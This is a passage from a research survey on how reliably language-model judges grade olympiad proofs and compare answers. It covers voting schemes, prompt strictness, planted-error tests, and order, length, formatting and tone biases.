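The small gain shows that most of o3's errors repeat from run to run. Suppose the squared error has a fixed part S, which is the same in every run, and a random part N, which averaging five runs divides by five. The root-mean-square error was 1.265 for a single run and 1.169 for the average of five, so

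S + N = 1.265² = 1.60 and S + N/5 = 1.169² = 1.37.

This gives N ≈ 0.29 and S ≈ 1.31, so roughly four-fifths of the squared error would remain after any number of further runs.

The researchers read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had badly misgraded. It gave too much credit to proofs whose layout followed the marking scheme, even when the central claim was false, and to proofs that used sophisticated machinery. In one proof, Gemini built an elaborate argument about the heights of paths but never checked that the paths don't cross, which the argument needs. Sometimes ProofGrader took off only a point or so for a claim's missing justification, when the claim was false and the whole proof depended on it.

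The opposite errors were about as common. In one case DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, then restarted and found a valid proof. A human examiner grades the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and gave the proof a very low grade. It also tended to deduct points twice for one flaw, once for a missing step in the scheme and again for a major error in the proof. Clearer instructions might prevent both mistakes, since they concern marking conventions rather than mathematics.

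### Picking the best of sixteen proofs

A developer may not need accurate grades if the judge only has to choose the best of several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded them all. Choosing the proof with the highest expert grade for each problem would give an average of 4.62 out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, and those of an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

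The binary judge did so badly largely because it can't rank proofs that get the same verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues note that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth 6 or more. On the other 15, even a perfect binary judge would reject all 16 proofs and choose among them at random, while a judge with a scale can still find a proof worth 4. ProofGrader also had the advantage of five runs, so the finer scale may not explain the whole difference.

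ProofGrader also beat two methods based on pairwise judging. One compares every pair of proofs, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 proofs, while ProofGrader needs 80 gradings. The other is a knockout tournament, which needs only 15 comparisons per bracket. Selection also tolerates more error than grading, because only the order of the grades matters. But the experts also used marking schemes to grade these proofs, so a judge using a different scheme would probably choose less well.

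### Strict and lenient prompts

A new theorem has no marking scheme or reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without either on three sets of human-graded, olympiad-level proofs, including ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench. IMO-GradingBench, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 expert-graded proofs that Google DeepMind's models wrote for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Luong and colleagues asked models to sort these proofs into four bands of roughly equal size, also without a reference. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

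Naik and colleagues asked for only a pass or fail, and on the graded sets they counted a proof as correct only if people had given it 7 out of 7. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost all of the small models' disadvantage came from false acceptances, which were 13.3 percentage points more common than in the large models. The rates of false rejection differed by only 1.1 points on average. (The paper calls a false acceptance a "false negative", because it treats finding an error as the positive result.)

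The prompt could matter more than the model. One of the three prompts gives minimal instructions, another has the judge mark the proof out of 7, and the third, called GIMO, requires a strict check of every step. GIMO lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, by 27.3 points. With GIMO, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, so GPT-5.2 must have rejected more than half of the sound ones for its accuracy to drop that much. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working one step at a time can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

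Yet GIMO was the best of the three prompts that Mahdavi and colleagues tried on the untrained Qwen3-30B. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly everything, and only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. GIMO raised that share to 57.6%, and the model still accepted 87.1% of the correct proofs. The most likely explanation is that a strict prompt helps a judge that is far too lenient and harms one that is already careful. Ma and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Telling models to follow the marking scheme exactly reduced errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini but increased them for o3, which did best when told to credit valid alternatives.

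So a prompt that works for one judge may fail for another, and anyone who changes the model should test the prompt again. A few dozen proofs of known quality, some sound and some flawed, would be enough to reveal a shift as large as GPT-5.2's.

### Whether the verdict repeats

Naik and colleagues also ran each judge three times on every proof with the same prompt and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The small models were up to about 25% less consistent than the large ones, a much bigger gap than the one in accuracy. More reasoning made every model they compared more consistent.

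On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in all three runs for 76.8% of the proofs. If a judge accepts a given proof with probability p, three independent runs all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance that two runs disagree is therefore two-thirds of the chance that three don't all agree. Here that is 2/3 × 23.2%, or about 15.5%, so running the judge again would reverse its verdict on roughly one proof in six.

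Overall scores are steadier than single verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) changed the reasoning setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ten of the model's 200 verdicts changed while its accuracy stayed at 84.0%. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the verdict on any one proof is stable.

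### Repeating the error and repairing the proof

Naik and colleagues read the false acceptances and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed step and approves it, as GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did with a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. Other times the judge repairs the proof without saying so. One proof left a key claim unjustified, and GPT-OSS-120B supplied its own argument, then passed the proof as if the writer had included that argument.

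The second pattern is a particular risk with capable judges. A judge that can fill a gap in a proof may not notice it, even though the gap is still there. One of the researchers' prompts makes use of this habit by telling the judge to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair needs any specific changes.

The researchers tested whether small models could find the errors at all. They had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the same errors. The search produced 12 prompts, and at least one of them led the model to the right error in 137 of the proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the right error in 108. The researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's descriptions by hand, so the descriptions may contain mistakes.

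This shows that the small model can find most errors when given the right prompt. It doesn't yet give a usable judge, because rejecting a proof whenever the model reports an error under any of the 12 prompts would also reject many sound proofs. Some prompts, used alone, led the model to reject up to 37.3% of sound proofs.

### A vote of twelve calls

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts and a voting rule that would also accept sound proofs. The resulting method calls the model 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use different prompts for checks such as whether each theorem's conditions hold and whether the proof proves exactly what the problem asked. The proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

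The five identical calls strongly affect the result under this rule. If all five reject a proof, it fails, because the other seven can't reach 8 votes. If all five accept it, only three of the other seven need to agree. The specialised prompts mostly decide the result when the five identical calls disagree with each other, or when nearly all the specialised prompts reject the proof.

On ProofBench, the vote raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and the share of proofs with three matching verdicts from 76.8% to 92.0%. By the formula above, the chance of a different verdict on a second run fell from about one in six to one in nineteen. Putting all the instructions into a single long prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the mixed set. Twelve runs of one prompt tend to make the same mistake, so the extra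 votes add little information.

Even with these gains, the small models don't match the large ones in every respect. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the vote falsely accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2, and falsely rejected 14% of sound ones. The results for GPT-OSS-120B may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers used 200 of the 1,000 proofs in the search.

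### Unanimity or majority

Grayzel asked whether cheap judges could match expensive ones when given a reference solution. The judges were not given the marking schemes and could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A grade of 6 or more counted as a pass, whether it came from a judge or a person.

On a random sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail grade 87.5% of the time in the best of its four runs and 85.1% on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed 86.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's average was statistically no more than five points worse than Opus's result. Grading the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus.

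Naik and colleagues found a gap of up to about ten points between small and large models, and Grayzel suggests that a reference closes it by supplying what a weaker judge can't work out alone. This is plausible and fits the ProofBench results, but reasoning settings may also contribute. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting, which raised its agreement from 72% to 84% in an earlier sample. Naik and colleagues used the high setting only for the large models in their main comparison.

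Grayzel then had three inexpensive models grade all 1,000 proofs, of which human graders had passed 341. The table shows the results for each model and for two voting rules. The error rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge or rule | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 9.6% | 18.8% | 81.5% |
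| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 18.2% | 11.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 27.8% | 4.7% | 64.0% |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| All three must pass | 87.9% | 6.8% | 22.3% | 85.5% |

Requiring unanimity raised precision from 74.4% to 85.5% but lowered recall, the share of sound proofs that pass, from 91.2% to 77.7%. Unanimity does slightly better on plain agreement, but the majority vote does better on balanced accuracy, 87.5% to 85.4%. Neither is better in general. Someone choosing proofs to publish or to train on would probably prefer unanimity, while someone who wants a shortlist for a human expert would prefer the majority vote, because the expert may never see a sound proof that the judges reject.

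The difference between the rules was more consistent across datasets than the ranking of the judges. On ProofBench, unanimity again had higher precision (88.7% against 78.6%) and lower recall (58.5% against 81.9%), but the order of the three judges by kappa reversed, with Gemma moving from last to first. Unanimity's agreement also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over four runs on the 200 proofs, compared with more than 2 points for GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek alone. Running GPT-OSS-120B three times and requiring all three runs to pass the proof gave 88.8% agreement, so much of the benefit doesn't require different models.

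Human graders had failed 45 of the 310 proofs that all three judges passed, or about one in seven. That rate overstates how often the judges passed a worthless proof, because 32 of the 45 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges weren't allowed to give those grades and had to choose between 1 and 6. The other 13 proofs had a human grade of 3 or less.

The figure of one wrong pass in seven applies only to a set in which about a third of the proofs are good. Suppose only 10% were good and the judges' error rates stayed the same. Out of 1,000 proofs, the judges would pass about 78 good ones and 61 bad ones, so 44% of the passes would be wrong. This matters for hard problems, where most attempts fail.

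### Solutions with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted errors in the official solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025. Each error was designed to lose particular points under the marking scheme, and the most common kinds were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts checked the resulting 48 solutions, a few of which had no errors.

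The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa and used 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value, a threshold from guidelines on automated scoring in education. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference and the marking scheme, and the highest value without them was 0.53. These are the averages over repeated single gradings for some of the models:

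| Judge | Reference and scheme | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The last three models did worse when they had more information. Ospanov and colleagues found that some of the smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. The test's design may be another reason, because each flawed solution is mostly a copy of the official one and a judge that checks for similarity will find it. Consistent with this, these three models overrated the solutions by 1.5 to 1.9 points when they had the reference, and on ProofBench, adding a reference to a marking scheme made judges more generous.

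Voting helped only a little, with the most common of 16 grades improving kappa by about 5% over a single grading when the judges had both documents. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers very similar, so there was little disagreement for a vote to settle.

Their own method, MABGrader, has the model argue for every possible grade. It writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7, and then the same model, with a different prompt, rates how fair each one is. There are only 16 rounds, so the method has to decide which justifications deserve another rating. In each round it picks the grade with the highest value of

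average rating + c√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the round, n is the number of ratings that the grade has had, and c is a constant, here 0.25. The second term is large for grades with few ratings, so a grade that did badly once may still get another chance. With both documents, this raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa from 0.45 with an ordinary vote to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained very little, going from 0.64 to 0.66. Making a judge defend a low grade may help most when it would otherwise be too generous.

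### Why the two studies disagree

Grayzel's results suggest that cheap models grade proofs about as well as anyone could ask, while Ospanov and colleagues' results suggest that no model grades them well enough. The strength of the models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It was the best single judge on Grayzel's full set and had the highest kappa of the models in the table above. The studies also agree that price is a poor guide to grading ability, since this cheap model did better on the planted errors than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

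Grayzel's kappas of about 0.7 can't be compared with Ospanov and colleagues' threshold of 0.70, because Grayzel's are for pass or fail and the threshold is for quadratic weighted kappa. If people give a proof 5 and the judge gives it 1, a pass-or-fail test counts the judge as right, because both grades are fails. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises the same disagreement 16 times as heavily as a difference of one point.

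The errors also differ in kind. Many model-written proofs fail completely, which makes them easy to grade. Ma and colleagues tested o3 on proofs by two small models, about 70% of which deserved 0. When given both documents, o3 had a mean grading error of 0.49, half its error on ProofBench. The planted errors leave most of a correct proof in place, so the judge has to find the flaw and decide which points to deduct.

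Ospanov and colleagues' judges had a marking scheme as well as a reference, so the added context should have helped them. Missing context can explain why their scores were even lower without either document, but context doesn't explain the gap between the two studies unless the reference misled the judges in the way suggested above.

The last difference is sample size. With 48 solutions, a kappa near 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, and the true margin is probably larger because the solutions come from only six problems. The best model's true kappa could therefore be above 0.70. But the experts' lead is clearer in other measures. The experts' grades differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while the most accurate model in single gradings, DeepSeek-V3.2, was off by 1.36 points.

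Together, the studies support using a model with a reference to pass or fail ordinary machine-written proofs if some errors are tolerable. They give much less support for trusting its partial marks, especially on nearly correct proofs. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

Averages are more reliable than individual grades. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference and grading guidelines, had it grade proofs by 14 models, and compared each model's average grade with the average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. If the error in a single grade has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, the error in an average of 30 grades has a standard deviation of 2/√30, or about 0.37. A judge can therefore rank models well even if its individual grades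 are unreliable.

### What a test of judges can reward

Errors in human grades limit what any of these tests can measure. On the Open Proof Corpus, a large set of pass-or-fail labels, Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the label 87.7% of the time when it took the majority of eight verdicts. The human graders' own accuracy is estimated at 90.4%. These figures are so close that the test can't show whether a new judge is better than a good existing one.

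A judge can also score well on such a test without checking any mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof as incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", correct if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and incorrect otherwise. It was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with a row of hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts was right 75.3% of the time.

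To catch this, the researchers made a second test from 19 hard problems with known final answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so a judge could not guess the verdict from the topic or the writer's habits. They trained Qwen3-30B as a judge on the Open Proof Corpus. Its precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0% on competition proofs, but only from 60.4% to 62.6% on the balanced test. They suspect that the model mostly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and did not get better at checking the mathematics.

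## Testing for the effects of order, length and formatting

Mahdavi and colleagues' rule about triangles and hyphens showed that features unrelated to the mathematics can predict whether a proof is sound. Such a feature is a shortcut if a judge uses it to reach its verdict. To look for shortcuts, researchers usually change one feature, keep the quality the same and count how many verdicts change. For example, they might add headings and bold type to a solution that lost a comparison, without changing its content. If that solution now wins, the formatting probably affected the verdict.

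The test is misleading if the change also affects quality. A longer version of a proof may supply a missing step, in which case the judge is right to prefer it. The test is also misleading if the verdict would have changed anyway, since many judges give different verdicts when run again on the same prompt.

### The order test

Order is the easiest feature to test. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same winner both times in 70 pairs, whichever answer came first in 22, and whichever came second in 8. Its inconsistency is 30%, and its lean towards the first answer is 22 − 8 = 14 percentage points. A judge that guessed on close pairs could be just as inconsistent, but it would be expected to split those 30 pairs evenly and so have no lean. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 less than 2% of the time.

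A judge's preference for the first answer can change the result of a comparison between two systems. Suppose system X wins 42 of the 70 consistent pairs and system Y wins 28. In the other 30 pairs, the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 22 and whichever comes second in 8. X would then win 42 + 22 = 64 of the 100 pairs if its answers always came first, but only 42 + 8 = 50 if they always came second, and the systems would look equal.

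Zheng and colleagues call a pair a tie when the two orders give different winners. X then has 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties, so its score is 57% if a tie counts as half a win and 60% if ties are excluded. Showing each pair once in a random order also gives X 57 wins on average and needs half as many judgments. But the random order then decides the winner of the 30 inconsistent pairs, so the result typically varies by about three wins either way.

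If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, counting the pair as a tie removes the bias toward one position, but it treats the judge's inconsistency as evidence that the answers are equally good. When every pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer, each tie means the judge failed to identify the correct one.

Some of the inconsistency may have causes other than order. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 438 pairs twice in the same order, and it changed 116 of its verdicts. A swap test on that judge would therefore show a lot of inconsistency even if order had no effect.

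*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeats the original prompt to measure how often verdicts change by chance. It subtracts the share of verdicts that change on a repeat from the share that change after the swap, and calls the difference the excess. If the judge in the example changes 10% of its verdicts on a repeat, its excess is 30 − 10 = 20 points. This slightly understates the effect of order, because a chance change can cancel a change caused by the swap. If the two are independent, order affects 25% of the pairs, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

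### What MT-Bench found in 2023

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of their 80 first-turn questions twice, then had judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, favoured the answer shown first on 30% and favoured the answer shown second on 5%. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on only 24% and favoured the answer shown first on 75%.

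This was a hard test, because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Consistency was also higher on maths and coding questions (86%) than on writing questions (42%). Zheng and colleagues warn that the maths verdicts could still often be wrong, so a judge can be consistent because it makes the same mistake in both orders.

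To test the effect of length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the rephrased copy above the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred 91% of the padded answers to the originals, while GPT-4 preferred 9%. One padded answer about molecular biology had an item labelled "Transcription rephrased" above the original item on transcription, and GPT-3.5 judged the padded answer more detailed. The test covered only repeated material in lists and did not examine reasoning.

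### CALM's catalogue

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to twelve biases in a framework called CALM. Besides order and length, CALM covers emotional tone, irrelevant remarks, faulty logic, a judge's preference for its own answers, and labels such as a fake citation. It does not test formatting. Its main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. The judge in the order example would have a robustness rate of 70%.

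CALM's order test uses general requests, from coding to role play. Its tests for length, tone and faulty logic use school maths, competition maths and science questions. As Lukassen and colleagues explain, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each question, and both reach the correct result. The worse answer is only less clear. On a question about the price of a pen, the better answer sets out the subtraction plainly, and the worse one ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". These tests therefore involve less reasoning than their questions suggest, because the judge only has to choose the clearer of two correct solutions. The length test can't show whether a long wrong solution would beat a short correct one.

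### Fallacy oversight

Ye and colleagues call it "fallacy oversight" when a judge ignores faulty logic because the final result is right. In their example, two answers reach the correct conclusion that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. The reason given in the first is that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, and in the second that 3.8 has fewer digits. The second reason is faulty because the same rule would make 3.8 greater than 4.25.

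The test for fallacy oversight uses a model to rewrite the better answer so that its reasoning makes no sense but its conclusion stays the same. The other answer is now the better one, so the judge should change its verdict. A high robustness rate, which means the judge usually kept its verdict, is therefore a bad sign in this test, although it is a good sign in the others.

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test on 500 maths and science questions. After correcting for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo stuck with the broken answer in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 1%. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so in 2% to 10%.

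Those low rates are only weak evidence that the newer judges check logic. The rewriting prompt asked for reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible", and the broken solution to the pen problem involves unicorn horns and a dragon's scale, which a judge can reject without checking any mathematics. An error like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 looks far more like ordinary working. GPT-4.1 missed most of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify, which came from models' real attempts at olympiad problems. A harder version of CALM's test would change only one step of a solution, much as Ospanov and colleagues did with official olympiad solutions.

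In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave fallacy oversight out of JudgeBiasBench, their set of bias tests. They classify it as an error rather than a bias, because the judge misjudges the quality of the reasoning without being swayed by an irrelevant feature. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since removing headings won't help a judge that can't follow the argument. But a verdict alone doesn't show which problem a judge has. Naik and colleagues' search for prompts showed that a judge that misses a flaw may still find it when asked differently. One way to find out would be to show the judge the same steps without the final answer. If it then found the flaw, it had probably been using the correct answer as a shortcut.

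### Order effects in newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues tested for order effects by measuring how much more often a model changed its verdict when the answers were swapped than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the five models from 2026. Comparing against repeated prompts makes a large difference, because swapping the answers changed 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but asking again without swapping them changed 9%.

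Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also concluded that order hardly matters, after testing five models between April and June 2025. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference for either position, every model scored within 0.04 of 0. This is weak evidence, because each of the 50 pairs consisted of two identical answers, and Zheng and colleagues' judges had already called such pairs ties in 2023. But on real pairs from MT-Bench, judging each pair in both orders and counting disagreements as ties raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, but others may be due to the effect of order on close pairs.

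JudgeBiasBench uses general requests with human preferences. It counts only the verdicts that were right before the change and reports the share that became wrong. Moving the better answer from first place to second made between 8% and 10% of these verdicts wrong for DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25% for Kimi K2, and 46% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

Counting only verdicts that were right at first prevents a judge that always picks badly from looking robust. But an unstable judge will lose some right verdicts by chance, and this measure ignores the wrong verdicts that the judge corrects. Across the benchmark's twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 right verdicts and corrected 291 wrong ones, so instability may explain much of its apparent bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and corrected only 118, which is much clearer evidence that the changes misled it.

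Cheaper judges may bring order effects back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Their order excess ranged from 8 to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Two of them are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, and their excess was 8 and 14 points, compared with 6 for the original model. It isn't clear from the study whether the extra training or the lack of a written explanation is responsible. The probabilities give some indication of which verdicts are likely to be reversed. In most of the bias tests, the changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

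Casu and colleagues tested diffusion language models, which fill in a block of text at once instead of writing one token at a time. An ordinary language model processes the first answer without using the second. A diffusion model can in principle read in both directions, so it might be less sensitive to order. On nine of CALM's tests, the three diffusion judges had an average robustness rate about five points higher than three comparable ordinary judges. Most of the gap came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and without it the lead was 0.8 points, within the margin of error. Two judges built on the same Gemma model had almost identical rates, 87.9% and 87.7%.

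### Length

Soumik's length test used 50 questions, ten each on maths, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. A model wrote a short answer to each and an expanded version that was supposed to add no facts. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The score was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

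The preferences ran in opposite directions, but Claude's apparent preference for short answers could easily be chance, because with 50 pairs the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.14. The pairs were also imperfect, since 16 of the "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals. It is safer to conclude that Llama and Gemini Pro favoured longer answers and that Claude and GPT-4o showed no clear preference.

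A judge should sometimes prefer the longer answer. Soumik tested whether judges do by pairing 25 full answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. Every judge picked the full version at least 88% of the time.

The effect of length may also depend on which answer is padded. CALM pads only the worse answer. When Lukassen and colleagues did this, it changed at most 3% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, but padding the better answer changed between 10% and 19%. The newer judges penalized padding, which CALM's original design would have missed. Whether this is a bias is debatable, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity, and padding makes a clear answer less clear.

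On JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, making the worse answer longer and the better one shorter reversed 31% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The models are older, and the questions are general. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had preferred, which left 291 of the 500 length pairs. This filter helps ensure that the rewriting hasn't made the better answer worse than the other, but it also removes the pairs in which the change in length led Gemini to the wrong verdict, so it may make the test too easy.

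People also prefer longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, found a bias towards longer responses of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in model judges. Only the difference between these figures is a fault if the model is meant to predict human preferences, but its whole bias is a fault if it is meant to find the correct proof.

For reasoning, a better test includes cases where the wrong answer is longer than a correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 65% would have a length bias of 20 points. *One Bias After Another* (2026), on reward models, uses maths questions with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184 and a padded correct one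 averaging 477. The short and padded answers are equally correct, so a reward model shouldn't rank only one of them above the wrong answer.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short correct reasoning chains with long wrong ones, and long correct chains with short wrong ones. Its hardest cases pair a bare correct answer with a long, wrong chain. The bare answer should win if the judge's job is to choose the correct result, but it gives no argument to evaluate if the job is to assess reasoning.

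### Formatting and tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length or order on most of Soumik's judges. Each test pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik presented each pair in both orders. A score of 1 would mean that the judge always chose the formatted version, and 0 that it had no preference.

| Judge | All 50 questions | Maths | Creative writing |
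|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

Gemini Pro and Claude chose the formatted solution every time in maths, though there were only ten maths questions. Headings may make a technical answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to settle what readers prefer, and the results don't show whether these two liked headings more in maths.

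These scores also don't show how large a difference in quality formatting can outweigh. When two answers have identical content, even a slight preference for formatting can decide every pair. JudgeBiasBench comes closer to the real risk by adding attractive formatting to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. This reversed 14% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, 18% of DeepSeek-R1's, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and between 20% and 50% of those of seven reward models. These were again general requests, so the results don't show how often good formatting would get a false proof accepted.

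Emotional tone had the strongest effect on the maths and science questions. Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the answers that had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone but reached the same result. When the better answer had such a tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. One angry solution includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judges were prompted to choose the more helpful answer, so marking down a line like that may be reasonable. But a developer who used the same prompt to compare reasoning would partly be measuring tone.

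### What the remedies gain and cost

The prompts in these studies often include an instruction to ignore order and length, which is easy to add but seems to have little effect. When Zheng and colleagues removed the warning about order, along with the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. The researchers did not adopt the examples, because greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy and the examples might introduce new biases.

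Soumik compared nine strategies. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the correct label for a minimal prompt and three of the others. The strategy of asking in both orders records a tie when the two verdicts disagree. The combined strategy does this too, but its prompt asks for scores on five criteria and step-by-step analysis. Both strategies need two calls per pair. The MT-Bench labels are human preferences, while LLMBar tests whether a judge can pick the answer that follows an instruction when the other is superficially appealing.

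| Judge | Test | Minimal prompt | Both orders | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
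| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and gave Gemini Flash the best result, 71.0%, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro hardly changed.

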